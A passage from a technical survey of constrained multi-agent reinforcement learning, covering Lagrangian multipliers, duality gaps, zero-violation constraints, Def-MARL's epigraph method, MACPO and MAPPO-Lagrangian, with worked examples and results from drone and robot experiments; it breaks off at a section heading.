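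The same reasoning applies to any team whose members see the full state, share the multipliers and break ties by a common rule. Such a team acts as one decision-maker, so the theorem on state augmentation covers it if the trained policies maximize the Lagrangian. A shared multiplier can replace a shared coin flip, but it satisfies the limits only over many epochs, not in expectation before each epoch.

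However, the robots' copies of the multipliers have to agree. In a simulation of the two-ward example where the second robot always uses the values from one update earlier, the robots soon meet only in every other run. Both wards still receive more than their minimum, but the average reward drops from 2 to 1, which is less than the 5/4 that the robots could earn by randomizing independently, without any multiplier.

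*Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2025) deals with robots whose copies of the multipliers may differ. A team must keep each of several zones occupied for a given share of the time, with fewer robots than zones. Each robot sees only its own position and its own copy of the multipliers, one per zone. Robots that come into contact pass on one-bit messages about which zones were occupied, and each robot updates its copy from the messages it has received. Each update also scales the old multiplier by $1-\alpha$, which keeps differences between the copies from building up.

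With $M$ zones, the long-run share of time in each zone is, with probability 1, at least its threshold minus $\sqrt{\alpha M}$. The theorem assumes, among other things, that a robot can remain in a zone, that the trained policies are accurate enough, and that $\alpha$ is large enough given the quality of communication. Poorer communication requires a larger $\alpha$, which allows a larger shortfall.

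In the experiment, five simulated robots patrolled six zones on a university floor, with thresholds from 10% to 60%. They met all the thresholds in each of five runs of 40,000 steps. Robots could communicate when they had line of sight, or through a wall within a set range. The team missed at least one threshold when this range was well below 4 metres, and met them all when it was above 4 metres. The theorem guarantees much less than this. With the experiment's $\alpha$ of 0.01, it allows a shortfall of 0.245 in each of the six zones, so it guarantees nothing for the zones with thresholds of 10% and 20%.

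The task also doesn't test whether multipliers can replace correlated randomness. The thresholds add up to 2.1 robots' time, and there are five robots. Four of them could each stay in one zone while the fifth divided its time between the two least demanding zones. The objective is zero, so if independent robots can meet the thresholds this way, they give up no reward and there is no duality gap. The experiment is still useful because it shows that robots with private positions can learn to divide up the zones from a common signal.

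### Guarantees for the last iterate

For a single decision-maker, researchers have found several ways to make the policy itself settle. The most common is regularization, which removes the ties between policies. An entropy bonus of weight $\tau$ rewards the agent for randomizing. In the example with the risky action, the best probability of taking it becomes

$$x=\frac{1}{1+e^{(\lambda-1)/\tau}},$$

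which falls smoothly as the multiplier rises instead of jumping from 1 to 0. With $\tau=0.1$ and a step size of 0.1, the multiplier settles at about 1.11 and $x$ at 0.25, the solution. In larger problems the bonus usually costs some reward, so an accurate answer needs a small $\tau$. The response to the multiplier is then steep, and the step size has to shrink as well. In this example it must stay below about $10.7\tau$, or the updates overshoot and never settle.

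Many methods also add a term $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lambda^2$ to the dual function. This speeds up convergence but pulls the multiplier towards zero, so the updates settle on a policy whose cost exceeds its limit by $\mu\lambda$. With $\mu=\tau=0.1$, the agent in the example has a cost of 0.356 instead of 0.25, and with both weights at 0.01, the cost is 0.260.

The augmented Lagrangian method of Lu and colleagues penalizes the square of the excess cost instead. With penalty weight $\beta$, the maximizer in the example is $x=0.25+(1-\lambda)/\beta$ whenever this lies between 0 and 1. At the optimal multiplier of 1, the maximizer is exactly 0.25, with no tie or bias, and each multiplier update halves the distance to 1. However, a squared expected cost isn't a sum of fixed per-step rewards, so the algorithm has to use pseudo-rewards that change with the policy.

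In their later paper on dual descent, Lu and colleagues use entropy regularization again and drop a common assumption that the starting distribution covers every state. The table gives the rates for finite problems, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $\epsilon$ is the permitted error in both reward and cost.

| Method | Work needed | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented Lagrangian | $\epsilon^{-6}$ gradient evaluations | Known values, starting states cover all states |
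| Dual descent, policy problem solved accurately at each multiplier | $\epsilon^{-2}$ gradient evaluations | Known values |
| One policy step per multiplier update | $\epsilon^{-5}$ gradient evaluations | Known values |
| One policy step per update, after a well-solved first problem | $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ gradient evaluations | Known values |
| Regularized method of Tran and colleagues | $\epsilon^{-6}$ episodes | Unknown environment, learner must explore |

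The last row improves on an earlier $\epsilon^{-14}$. For an error of 0.01, $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ is ten million and $\epsilon^{-6}$ is a trillion. Both regularized approaches assume Slater's condition.

The guarantees are harder to maintain when the policy is a formula with a limited number of features instead of a table of action probabilities. The $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ rate carries over only if the features represent the action values with an error of order $\epsilon^4$, or about $10^{-8}$ at $\epsilon=0.01$, which no ordinary neural network is guaranteed to achieve. According to Lu and colleagues, the augmented Lagrangian requires an error of order $\epsilon^{16}$.

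These theorems apply to a team only if a central controller chooses the joint action, so they don't cover product policies. The regularized proofs need a unique maximizer at each multiplier, and the augmented Lagrangian proof needs a convex set of occupancy measures. In the two-ward example with equal multipliers, the entropy bonus makes the best joint policy unique, but that policy correlates the agents' actions. Among product policies, a small bonus still leaves two equally good maximizers, one near "always A" and one near "always B".

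The augmented Lagrangian looks more promising for independent agents, at least in Alatur and colleagues' two-action game. The best permitted product policy in that game, $p=q=\sqrt{1/2}$, is only a saddle point of the ordinary Lagrangian. Direct calculation shows that, with a multiplier of $3-\sqrt2$ and a penalty weight above about 15, it becomes the unique best product policy for the augmented Lagrangian, despite the duality gap. The agents may still fail to find it, because the policy $(1,1)$ remains a local maximum where gradient learning can stop.

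### Optimal policies spend the whole cost budget

A last-iterate theorem with error $\epsilon$ allows the final policy's cost to exceed the limit $d$ by $\epsilon$. Such violations are hard to avoid because the solution usually lies exactly at the limit. For a finite discounted CMDP with one cost, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if every policy that maximizes reward without the constraint exceeds $d$, then every optimal permitted policy has a cost of exactly $d$.

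To prove this, suppose that an optimal permitted policy had a cost below $d$. Mixing a small enough share of an unconstrained maximizer's occupancy measure into that policy's would raise the reward while keeping the cost within the limit, so the policy would not have been optimal.

When a policy's expected cost is exactly at the limit, any error that raises it violates the constraint. The delivery robot at the depot takes the corridor a quarter of the time and has exactly 0.2 expected collisions. If the real hospital is busier than the simulator and both routes cause 10% more collisions, the robot has 0.22 expected collisions. A robot trained with a limit of 0.18 would take the corridor a fifth of the time and have 0.198 expected collisions in the busier hospital, still within 0.2. This margin lowers its reward from 7 to 6.8, a drop equal to the multiplier of 10 times the 0.02 reduction in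 the limit.

Fan and colleagues draw the opposite practical lesson and regard unused budget as lost reward. Each update of their algorithm has one part that raises reward without changing cost, to a first approximation, and another that moves the cost towards the limit, whether it is above or below. When the policy is safer than required, the second part makes it less safe. This is sensible for an energy budget that the designer can measure accurately, but for collisions it removes the margin that would absorb errors in the simulator or the cost estimates, unless the designer has already built one into the limit.

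The boundary result also holds for a restricted class of policies if that class contains an exact solution of the unrestricted problem. For a team of independent agents, this condition is equivalent to zero duality gap. With a gap, the best product policy can have a cost strictly below the limit. If the limit in the two-action game is 0.4 instead of 0.5, independent agents do best by playing $(1,1)$, which earns a reward of 3 at zero cost. Product policies with a cost of exactly 0.4 earn at most 2.94.

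## What changes when no violation is allowed

An optimal policy usually causes as many collisions as its limit allows, so a hospital that wants no collisions must set the limit to zero or use another kind of constraint. Papers use "zero violation" for three different requirements.

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) uses "zero violation" to mean that the expected cost never exceeds its limit, not even by the small error that most convergence theorems allow. If the limit is 0.2 expected collisions per run, a robot with exactly 0.2 meets it even though it still has collisions, while a robot with 0.201 does not.

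A stricter constraint requires the expected cost to be zero. If costs are never negative, their average is zero only when every outcome with positive probability has zero cost, so the robot almost surely never collides.

A state-wise constraint instead requires some safety function $h$ to satisfy $h\le 0$ at every step. If the cost is positive exactly when $h$ is, this permits the same policies as an expected cost of zero, apart from events of probability zero. The two constraints are no longer equivalent when the learned policy satisfies them only approximately. An expected cost of 0.001 is close to zero, but it could mean that the robot always crashes from one starting position that occurs once in a thousand runs, which a check at that position would reveal.

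### A multiplier that cannot fall

With non-negative costs and a limit of zero, no policy can have a cost strictly below the limit, so Slater's condition always fails. In the earlier example with the risky and the safe action, the duality gap was still zero, but every multiplier of at least 1 was optimal.

In finite problems, a limit of zero removes the duality gap that independent agents can face under positive limits. The argument below is not from the papers discussed here. Any joint policy has the same reward and costs as some lottery over deterministic policies. If the lottery has zero expected cost, every policy in it has zero cost, and at least one of them earns as much reward as the lottery does. That policy splits into one deterministic policy per agent, so requiring independence does not lower the best permitted reward. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so a large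 enough multiplier makes every unsafe one worse than the best safe one, and the dual value equals the best permitted reward. In Alatur and colleagues' two-action game, lowering the limit from 1/2 to 0 makes both the best permitted reward and the dual value 3, closing the gap of $\sqrt2-1$.

In such problems, a Lagrangian method that struggles at a limit of zero is therefore struggling with training and not with duality. (Continuous problems can still have a gap, as in the earlier example where any positive speed earned the full reward.)

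The multiplier may have to be very large, and it grows most slowly when harm is rare. It must be at least as large as the most extra reward per unit of cost that any unsafe policy offers over the best safe one. If a shortcut earns 1 more than the best safe route and causes a collision once in a thousand runs, the multiplier has to reach 1,000. With a step size of 0.1, each update adds only 0.0001, so this takes ten million updates.

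When the limit is zero, the usual update changes $\lambda$ to $\lambda+\eta\,C(\pi)$. Since $C(\pi)$ is never negative, the multiplier never falls. This is harmless with exact policies. In the two-action example, the multiplier passes 1 after about ten updates, the agent switches permanently to the safe action, and the multiplier stops rising. But a learning agent keeps exploring. If it still takes the risky action 1% of the time, the multiplier grows by 0.001 at every update and reaches about 101 after 100,000 updates.

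The policy gradient then grows too, because it is $\nabla V-\lambda\nabla C$. In the example, the slope with respect to the probability of the risky action goes from 1 at the start to $-100$. Zhang and colleagues argue that this growth makes the training of Lagrangian methods unstable when the limit is zero. The growth may be only part of the explanation, since their experiments clip large gradients and use Adam, an optimizer that rescales its steps. Rescaling doesn't restore the balance between the reward and cost terms, though. At a multiplier of 101, the reward has about 1% of the total weight, and noise in the cost estimates can easily outweigh it.

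### Def-MARL and the epigraph form

Zhang and colleagues' method, Def-MARL, replaces the multiplier with a reward target. The agents are identical and have deterministic dynamics. Each agent observes and communicates only within a limited radius, although messages can pass from neighbour to neighbour. The function $h_i$ is positive when agent $i$ violates its constraint, for instance by getting too close to an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues minimize a task cost, and the reward $V(\pi)$ used here is the negative of that cost. Let $H(\pi)$ be the largest value of any $h_i$ at any step. The multi-agent safe optimal control problem is then to maximize $V(\pi)$ subject to $H(\pi)\le 0$.

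The epigraph form adds an auxiliary number $b$, a target that the reward must reach. The team maximizes $b$ subject to $H(\pi)\le0$ and $V(\pi)\ge b$. Both conditions hold exactly when the larger of $H(\pi)$ and $b-V(\pi)$ is at most zero, so the problem becomes

$$\max_b\; b\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_\pi\,\max\{H(\pi),\;b-V(\pi)\}\le 0.$$

The inner problem is to find the best policy for a given target. The outer problem is to find the highest target that a safe policy can reach. This restates the original problem without requiring convexity, so it is also valid for agents that act independently. Because the target is added to the reward instead of multiplying it, a large target does not enlarge the gradient.

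Suppose a drone can take one of three routes past an obstacle. The direct route has reward 10 but passes 0.3 metres too close. The middle route has reward 8 with 0.1 metres to spare, and the wide route has reward 6 with 0.5 metres to spare. The table gives the inner objective for each route.

| Target $b$ | Direct | Middle | Wide | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 | Wide |
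| 7 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 1 | Middle |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0 | 2 | Middle |
| 9 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | Direct |

The highest target with an inner minimum of zero or less is 8, and the route for that target is the best safe one. With a target of 9, the drone would fly the unsafe route.

During a run, the target shrinks by the reward the team has already earned. If the target is 8 and the team earns 3 on the first step, it needs to earn 5 over the remaining steps. The best action therefore depends only on the current state and the remaining target, so ordinary reinforcement learning can solve the inner problem. Def-MARL trains on random starting states and random targets, with the target as an extra input to each agent's policy network. Training improves safety where the worst $h_i$ exceeds the reward shortfall, and improves reward everywhere else.

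### Can each agent choose the target alone?

The agents have to solve the outer problem without a central controller when they act. No agent can check $V(\pi)\ge b$ from its own observations, because the team shares the reward. Zhang and colleagues show that this check is unnecessary, because the team can take the highest target $b^\star$ whose trained policy $\pi^\star$ is safe.

To see why, suppose that some safe policy $\tilde\pi$ earned more than $\pi^\star$. Set a new target $b^\dagger=V(\tilde\pi)+H(\tilde\pi)$, at which $\tilde\pi$ has an inner value of exactly $H(\tilde\pi)$. The best policy $\pi^\dagger$ for this target does no worse, so $H(\pi^\dagger)\le H(\tilde\pi)\le0$ and $V(\pi^\dagger)\ge V(\tilde\pi)>V(\pi^\star)$. But $\pi^\star$ was the best policy for $b^\star$, where it has a larger reward shortfall than $\pi^\dagger$. This is possible only if its shortfall is no greater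 than $H(\pi^\dagger)$, and hence

$$b^\star\;\le\;V(\pi^\star)+H(\pi^\dagger)\;<\;V(\tilde\pi)+H(\tilde\pi)\;=\;b^\dagger.$$

So a higher target than $b^\star$ also has a safe policy, which contradicts the choice of $b^\star$. In the drone example, this rule raises the target to 8.3 instead of 8. At 8.3, the direct route is about to replace the middle one, but the chosen route is still the same as at 8.

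For distributed use, each agent $i$ finds the highest target $b_i$ at which it is itself safe, and the team adopts the smallest $b_i$. The proof assumes that no two targets lead to the same reward, which implies that lowering the target from $b^\star$ never increases the team's worst violation. The last step applies this result to each agent separately. This is not justified, because a lower target can shift the danger from one agent to another. The following counterexample, again not from the paper, has one decision and three possible targets.

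| Joint plan | Chosen at target | Reward | $h_1$ | $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | −1 | 0.5 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 0.4 | −1 |
| C | 8 | 8 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Agent 1 is safe under plan A and reports 10. Agent 2 is unsafe under A but safe under B, so it reports 9. The team adopts 9 and carries out plan B, and agent 1 violates its constraint. A target of 8 would have kept both agents safe. Versions with a continuous range of plans and targets fail in the same way. The theorem holds if lowering the target never makes any agent less safe. When that condition fails, the agents could lower a common target until all of them accept it, but this takes more messages.

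### Simulations and drone flights

In the main experiments, the agents did not exchange targets, and each used its own $b_i$. Six of the eight simulated tasks involved three agents moving on a plane among obstacles. They had to reach assigned goals (Target), cover unassigned goals (Spread), space themselves evenly on a circle (Formation) or a line (Line), pass through a narrow corridor (Corridor), or cover goals behind a large obstacle without losing contact (ConnectSpread). The other two tasks used a simulated running robot that had to stay behind a moving wall, with two or four agents each controlling some of its joints.

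Zhang and colleagues trained every method with three random seeds and tested it from 32 starting positions. Their safety rate is the share of agents that commit no violation during a whole run. They also tested sharing the targets in the six planar tasks:

| Task | Safety rate, own targets | Safety rate, shared target | Task cost, own targets | Task cost, shared target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 97.9% | 96.9% | 0.196 | 0.214 |
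| Spread | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.162 | 0.171 |
| Formation | 98.3% | 98.3% | 0.123 | 0.126 |
| Line | 98.6% | 98.3% | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| Corridor | 97.9% | 98.6% | 0.247 | 0.255 |
| ConnectSpread | 97.9% | 99.0% | 0.324 | 0.339 |

Sharing raised the task cost slightly in every task, as expected when agents adopt the most cautious target, but it didn't consistently improve safety. With 32 starts and three agents, a rate of 97.9% means two violating agents out of 96. These results are good for a learned policy, but they still include violations.

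The baselines were three fixed penalties and three versions of MAPPO-Lagrangian, a standard Lagrangian method for teams. Two of those versions used the official implementation's multiplier learning rate of $10^{-7}$, so the multiplier stayed close to its starting value of 1 or 5 and acted as another fixed penalty. The third version, with a higher learning rate, was visibly less stable in training. In a further test on Target, the multiplier kept rising at all three learning rates. In Corridor, a low penalty led the team to leave one agent behind, and a high one made it ignore the goals. Def-MARL matched the safety of the most cautious baselines with a much lower task cost in all eight tasks.

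Def-MARL used the same settings in every task, except for training length, the number of layers in one network and the range of targets sampled in training. In Spread, doubling that range raised the cost from 0.162 to 0.228, and cutting it to a quarter lowered the safety rate from 99.0% to 93.8%. The method needs a safety buffer against errors in its estimates. In Line, the largest buffer raised the safety rate from 93.4% to 100% compared with no buffer, but it also raised the cost from 0.102 to 0.127.

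A policy trained with eight agents still had a safety rate of 99.5% with 512 agents at the same density, or about 2.6 violating agents per run. Sharing targets raised the rate to 99.9%.

The hardware tests used small Crazyflie drones and compared Def-MARL with model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans ahead using a model of the drones' motion. Three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover a set of goals without entering each other's safety zones. Def-MARL succeeded from all 16 starting positions. Centralized MPC failed from all of them because it moved only the drone closest to the goals. When each drone was assigned a goal, centralized MPC succeeded in 14 of 16 trials. Decentralized MPC succeeded in 10. With seven drones, Def-MARL succeeded in all nine trials.

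In the other task, two drones had to keep a moving target in sight from outside its avoidance zone. Over 16 trials, Def-MARL lost sight of the target for an average of 85.5 time steps, compared with 206 for centralized MPC and 251 for decentralized MPC. Def-MARL and centralized MPC were safe in every trial, while decentralized MPC was safe in seven.

Def-MARL had no violations in 41 flights. Even after pooling the two tasks, this is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 7%. A laptop computed all the actions and simulated distributed control by giving each policy only local information. The tests included no other reinforcement learning method.

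The safety guarantee requires optimal policies and exact value functions, but the method is proved to converge only to local optima. The model also leaves out noise, disturbances and communication delays, and nothing in the method prevents violations during training. The experiments therefore provide only empirical evidence of safety.

### Tightened limits

To avoid exceeding an average limit, a learner can train against a stricter one. Bai and colleagues absorb the learning error by requiring each safety score to exceed its threshold by a margin $\kappa$, which for costs means lowering the limit from $d$ to $d-\kappa$. They prove that their algorithm comes within $\epsilon$ of the best reward with no excess expected cost, for one agent with finitely many states and a simulator that can sample the next state after any action. The algorithm needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples, ignoring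 logarithmic factors, compared with $1/\epsilon^5$ for the best earlier method.

The approach lowers the limit by $\kappa$, so it needs a policy with fewer expected collisions than the original limit allows. The delivery robot's long route has 0.1 expected collisions and the limit is 0.2, so $\kappa$ can be at most 0.1. If the original limit is zero, the lowered limit is negative and no policy can meet it. The safety proof also covers only the average.

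### A multiplier for every state

In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give each state its own multiplier. Let $F(x)$ be the discounted number of violations when starting from state $x$. Their method, ALaM, requires $F(x)\le0$ for every possible starting state and trains a neural network to output the multiplier $\lambda(x)$. They argue that a single multiplier makes an agent too cautious in safe places and not cautious enough near hazards. In a finite problem solved exactly, one large multiplier is enough, by the argument above, so any advantage of separate multipliers must come from easier learning.

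Networks of this kind tend to oscillate, because adjusting the multiplier for one state also changes it for similar states. ALaM therefore first calculates the desired value $\max\{0,\lambda(x)+\rho F(x)\}$ and then fits the network to it by regression. It also subtracts a penalty $\tfrac{\rho}{2}F(x)^2$ from the objective, which penalizes a violation before the multiplier has adjusted to it. In the two-action example with $\rho=5$ and a multiplier of 0, the agent takes the risky action with probability 0.2. The next multiplier is $5\times0.2=1$, which is optimal, and the agent then never takes the risky action.

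The convergence theorem guarantees an optimal and safe policy if the network is exact, the reward is concave in the policy, and $F$ is convex in the policy. Concavity fails easily, as in the example of the robot at the two junctions. The proof also assumes that an optimal multiplier exists, but one may not exist when the limit is zero. In the earlier example with reward $\sqrt a$ and cost $a$, no finite multiplier was optimal.

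The experiments measured safety on eight single-agent tasks, with five seeds each, and relaxed the limit from zero to $F(x)\le0.1$. With a discount factor of 0.99, this allows a steady rate of about one violation per 1,000 steps, and it lets the multipliers fall again. ALaM had the best overall balance of reward and cost among the methods compared, and it oscillated less than the same method with ordinary gradient updates for the multiplier network.

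### Staying where safety is still possible

A drone flying fast towards a wall one metre away has not yet violated a constraint, but it may be unable to stop. Li and Azizan therefore look for a controlled invariant set, a set of states in which the team can remain safe forever. They use no multipliers. Each agent learns a safety policy, which ignores reward, and a task policy. Inside the set, an agent may take an action only if the team could still stay safe afterwards by switching to its safety policies. Outside the set, each agent follows its safety policy.

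The agents improve their policies one at a time, in random order. With five robots and four moves each, they compare 20 actions per state instead of 1,024 joint actions. Li and Azizan prove that the safety policies converge to a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve the team's safety alone. But the method may miss part of the safe region. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor where both must move aside to pass. If neither does so at first, neither can make the situation safe by changing its policy alone. The algorithm may then treat the situation as unsafe, even though the robots could pass safely if both moved aside.

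The paper claims that the task policies converge to a generalized Nash equilibrium under the state-wise constraints. At that point, no agent can raise the team's reward by changing only its own policy while keeping the team within its safe set, though a joint change by several agents might still raise it. The guarantee assumes deterministic dynamics and exact values. The practical version, MADAC, approximates the scheme with neural networks, and the paper reports that it has fewer violations than existing methods, but still some.

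### Limiting violations during training

Meng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT*, aim for safety at every stage of training, in tasks where agents combine discrete choices with continuous ones. Despite their term "hard" safety, the constraint is the usual limit $d$ on expected discounted cost. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that a controller must drive down towards a safe level. TRIDENT uses the estimated future cost $L(s)$, plus a small allowance, and requires

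$$\mathbb{E}[L(s')]\;\le\;(1-\alpha)\,L(s)+\alpha\,d,$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If the limit is 0.2, the current value is 0.4 and $\alpha=0.1$, the expected next value may be at most 0.38. In practice, each agent in turn solves an approximate version of this constraint while staying close to its previous policy. If the current policy exceeds a limit, the agent takes a recovery step that reduces only the violated costs.

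The theorem bounds the total violation over $K$ training iterations by a multiple of $\sqrt K$. The average violation per iteration therefore goes to zero, but individual iterations can still exceed the limit, and the total may grow without bound. The theorem also assumes Slater's condition, so it does not apply to non-negative costs with a limit of zero.

In a simulation of drones that relay and process data, TRIDENT's two violation rates were 0.8% and 0.6%, a total of 1.4 percentage points. The totals were 5.9 for MACPO, 6.3 for MADAC and 10.0 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Replacing TRIDENT's Lyapunov constraint with an ordinary Lagrangian update raised its total to 8.3. TRIDENT's total also rose with team size, from 1.4 with four drones to 12.4 with 32. In a simulated road intersection, neither TRIDENT nor a shielded learner had any collisions during training, but the shielded learner earned less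 reward. Meng and colleagues caution that real deployments would need wider safety margins than their bounds certify.

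## How Lagrangian methods perform in trained multi-agent systems

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, the standard constrained learning algorithms for teams, which served as baselines in several of the experiments above. When such a method breaks a limit, a duality gap is only one possible reason. Training may also have stopped at a poor policy, the cost estimates may have been wrong, the agents may have had too little information, or the harm may not have been traced to the agent that caused it. No experiment so far separates all of these reasons, but some rule out one or two.

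### Sequential updates and their guarantee

In the theory behind both algorithms, every agent sees the full state and has its own cost limits. The agents update one after another in random order. This works for the reward because of an exact identity:

$$A(s,a)=\sum_{h=1}^{N}A_{i_h}\big(s,\,(a_{i_1},\dots,a_{i_{h-1}}),\,a_{i_h}\big).$$

The left side is the team's advantage, and each term on the right is the advantage of one agent's action given the actions of the agents before it. In a single step of the two-ward example, with both robots choosing at random, neither robot's choice has any advantage by itself. But once the first robot has picked ward A, picking A has an advantage of 1/2 for the second, which is also the pair's advantage. The sum of separate advantages, which Chen and colleagues used, would be zero here. If each agent in turn improves its own term and stays close to its old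 policy, the team's reward cannot fall.

For costs, Gu and colleagues rely on a bound. Write $\bar\pi$ for the new joint policy, $L_i(\bar\pi_i)$ for the change in agent $i$'s cost predicted from its own cost advantages, and $D$ for the largest KL divergence in any state (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The bound is

$$C_i(\bar\pi)\;\le\;C_i(\pi)+L_i(\bar\pi_i)+\nu_i\sum_{h=1}^{N}D(\pi_h,\bar\pi_h),\qquad \nu_i=\frac{4\gamma\max|A_i^{c}|}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

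where $A_i^c$ is the advantage of agent $i$'s own action for its cost. Each agent keeps the right side below its limit, and the resulting theorem promises that every policy met during training satisfies every constraint.

This inequality is false when one agent's actions affect another's later costs. Suppose robot 2 blocks a doorway with probability 1/2, and robot 1, which arrives one step later, then collides whatever it does. If robot 2 raises the probability to $1/2+\delta$, robot 1's expected cost rises by $\gamma\delta$. Robot 1's actions don't affect this cost, so $L_1$ and $\nu_1$ are both zero and the bound allows no increase. A positive $\nu_1$ would not fix the bound, because the KL divergence is only about $2\delta^2$, which is smaller than any positive multiple of $\delta$ once the step is small enough. The guarantee of safety at every iteration is therefore unproven when agents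 affect each other's later costs.

The neural version of MACPO would lose the guarantee in any case, because it replaces the largest KL divergence over all states with an average over sampled states, estimates the advantages from data, and drops the allowance $\nu_i\sum_h D$ from the cost constraint. It also treats reward and cost as linear functions of the network's weights and the divergence as a quadratic one. If no step within the trust region (the set of policies close enough to the current one) satisfies the linearized constraint, the agent takes a recovery step that only lowers cost. MACPO does compute multipliers, but they are for the small convex problem it solves for one agent at each update, so the duality gap of the team's problem does not affect them.

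MAPPO-Lagrangian builds on MAPPO, a method for teams that keeps updates small by clipping the ratio of new to old action probabilities. With $d_i$ as the limit, agent $i$ uses the combined advantage

$$A_i^{\lambda}=A_i-\lambda_i\big(A_i^{c}+C_i(\pi)-d_i\big).$$

The excess $C_i(\pi)-d_i$ is the same for every action, so in expectation it affects only the multiplier. Gu and colleagues justify the method by noting that the constrained problem is equivalent to maximizing over policies the minimum over multipliers, which is always true. The algorithm instead minimizes over multipliers the maximum over policies. Swapping the order doesn't change the optimal value for one agent's small step if the other agents stay fixed, the action probabilities are stored in a table and Slater's condition holds, because that problem is convex. For the whole team, the swap assumes strong duality.

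In the original experiments, several agents each controlled some joints of a simulated robot, which had to move without touching unsafe areas. Over five seeds, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both brought the cost close to zero from unsafe starting policies, while three unconstrained methods kept violating the limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward than MACPO, and on the harder tasks with a four-legged robot it outperformed unconstrained MAPPO. Neither constrained method earned more reward than HAPPO, the strongest unconstrained method.

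### Pushing a package past obstacles

A more recent test was much less favourable. In the transport task of *SafeDiSTL*, three agents push a shared package to a goal and must keep it at least 2 cm away from round obstacles. Each method was trained with six seeds for 15 million simulation steps, and every policy was tested from the same 500 starting positions. The table shows the results with one obstacle, as shares of runs.

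| Method | Reached the goal | No violation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no constraint | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| Equal shares of blame, cost at every step | 0.0% | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| Equal shares of blame, peak cost | 0.5% | 74.4% | 0.2% |
| *SafeDiSTL* | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

*SafeDiSTL* bases a run's cost only on its worst violation. Whenever the package comes closer to an obstacle than at any earlier step, the increase in violation is added to the cost. The method uses the simulator's derivatives to measure how strongly each agent's current action influences the clearance over the whole run. It assigns costs to the agents in those proportions, keeping their average equal to the team cost. For example, if the violation grows by 0.03 and the three agents' influences are in the ratio 4:1:1, the agents receive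 costs of 0.06, 0.015 and 0.015. The method updates the Lagrange multiplier using the undivided team cost.

The division uses only the size of an agent's influence, so an agent that pushes the package away from an obstacle can receive as much blame as one that pushes it closer. The paper acknowledges that preserving the total cost doesn't make the agents' updates follow the true gradient of the Lagrangian.

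The cause of MACPO's failure is the easiest to narrow down. A team that never moved the package would presumably never hit an obstacle, and independent agents can follow that policy without any randomness. MACPO neither learned this policy nor reached the goal. This suggests poor optimization or bad cost estimates, but the two can't be separated because the paper doesn't report how accurate the estimates were. Limited observation is an unlikely cause for any of the methods, because each agent observes the package, the goal, the obstacles and its teammates.

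The 33.4% figure doesn't show that MAPPO-Lagrangian exceeded its limit, because training limits the expected violation to a positive budget, while the table counts every run with any violation, however slight. If MAPPO-Lagrangian did exceed the budget, a duality gap could have contributed. Its use of separate networks did not rule out safer behaviour. One network shared by all agents is a special case of separate networks, so the policies that *SafeDiSTL* found were also available to MAPPO-Lagrangian.

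The two rows with equal shares of blame show variants that keep the network and training method of *SafeDiSTL* but give every agent the same cost. With the peak cost, dividing the blame instead of sharing it equally raised success in reaching the goal from 0.5% to 42.2% and had much less effect on violations. The team's constraint and the class of policies are the same in both cases, so a duality gap cannot explain the difference. Unclear responsibility can explain it, because a shared cost gives each agent a gradient that is right on average but includes noise from its teammates' actions. More data might reduce the harm from this noise.

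Yet both variants avoided violations far more often than MAPPO-Lagrangian, which also applies the same penalty to all agents. Something else must therefore explain much of MAPPO-Lagrangian's low avoidance rate. Its agents had separate networks, so each network learned from a third of the data. Its multipliers also restarted at every agent's update, so they did not accumulate past costs above the limit. The experiment changed both features at once, so it cannot show which mattered more.

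Every method performed worse with more obstacles. *SafeDiSTL* completed the task safely in 16.2% of runs with two obstacles and 3.5% with three, compared with 4.5% and 2.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. MACPO never reached the goal. With three obstacles, 21.2% of MAPPO-Lagrangian's runs had no violations, compared with 17.4% for *SafeDiSTL* and 62.2% for the variant with equal shares and peak cost, which never reached the goal. Dividing the blame made the agents more likely to move the package, which also led to more violations in the hardest setting.

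### Two tasks where the standard methods did better

In the second task, four agents had to pass through two barriers while staying close enough to communicate. MAPPO-Lagrangian kept the group connected throughout 56.6% of runs, about the same as *SafeDiSTL* (54.7%). *SafeDiSTL* reached the goal more often, and it did so while keeping the group connected in 43.9% of runs, compared with 32.8% for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 4.4% for MACPO.

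The third task was a simulated road network in which six outer regions send traffic through a shared centre. All three constrained methods kept the centre below its limit almost all the time. Compared with unconstrained MAPPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian completed 42.5% as many trips, MACPO 47.6% and *SafeDiSTL* 71.4%. The variant with equal shares and peak cost completed 78.6%, with the centre over its limit for a similarly small fraction of the time. Assigning unequal shares of the blame brought no benefit here, perhaps because each region adds to the congestion in much the same way.

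In the same tests, results depended strongly on the multiplier's update rule. In the navigation task, the variant with equal shares and a cost at every step stayed connected in 90.4% of runs when the multiplier was updated by ordinary gradient steps, but in only 12.0% with the Adam optimizer. In the traffic task, switching the peak-cost variant to Adam left the centre overloaded for as long as with unconstrained MAPPO, so the constraint no longer had any effect. Only the multiplier's optimizer changed, so neither a duality gap nor unclear responsibility can explain these failures.

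### Low costs from robots that can barely walk

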